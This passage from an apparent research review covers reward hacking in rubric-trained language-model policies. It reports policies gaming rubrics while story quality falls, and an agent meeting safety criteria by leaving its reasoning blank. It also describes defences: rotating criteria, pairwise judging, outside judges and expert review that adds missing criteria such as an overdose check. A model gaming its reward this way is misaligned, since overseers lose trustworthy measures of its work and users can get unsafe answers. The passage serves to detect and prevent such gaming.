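When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories using a fixed rubric, its reward rose nearly to the maximum, but its stories did not steadily improve. The trained models repeated phrases more often, and some stories contained stray words in other languages. The researchers also trained policies on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

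They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest, so the policy has less time to exploit any single criterion. The judge also compares answers with each other, so their rewards still differ somewhat even when all the answers are good. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

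On FictionBench, a separate writing test with GPT-5.2 as judge, the full method beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ordinary rubric training. Pairwise comparison without gradually introducing criteria reached 69.6%. Most of the improvement over ordinary rubric training on this test therefore came from how the judge used the rubric, and none of it required better criteria.

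Other teams block particular shortcuts. For example, He and colleagues added criteria to discourage gaming, and Loye and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward when an agent left its reasoning blank, because an agent could otherwise satisfy safety criteria by skipping the reasoning. To check for gaming, Bansal and colleagues had the final answers rated by two outside judges who had not seen the rubric. The average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 out of 1 when training included the rubric, so at least some of the gain was real.

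### Finding missing criteria

These measures do little when the rubric omits a requirement. An answer to the warfarin question that gave the right warning but recommended twice the maximum daily dose of paracetamol would score 0.8, because no criterion covers the dose. This error is systematic, so running the judge again or using a more accurate one would give the same score.

Researchers can find some gaps in a rubric before training. Zhang and colleagues tested their rubrics on answers that the rubric writers had not seen. Bansal and colleagues checked that scores under their rubric agreed with the experts' grades and ranked good queries above weak ones. Dhole and Agichtein showed a model experts' rubrics for similar questions, which made the rubrics it wrote more like those of experts and better at identifying good answers. For example, if a model saw a physician-written rubric for one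 drug interaction, it could include a dose check in its rubric for another.

Models seem particularly bad at anticipating mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about mistakes from model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the criteria were too vague to catch the policy's mistakes, and that writing better ones often takes human experience. Experts may therefore be most useful if they read the policy's answers and add criteria for the mistakes they find, instead of writing every rubric from scratch.

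The best answers to read are high-scoring ones from late in training, when gaming is most likely to appear. Lightman and colleagues similarly gave their raters wrong solutions that their reward model had rated highly. A specialist could also compare pairs of answers with nearly equal scores, without seeing the scores. A strong preference for one answer suggests that the rubric lacks a criterion, has the wrong weights or is hard for the judge to apply. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist who noticed the overdose could add the criterion "recommends more than the maximum daily dose" with a weight of −8, which would lower that answer's score from 0.8 to 0. The team would then rescore earlier answers to check that the new criterion catches the overdoses without penalizing safe advice.
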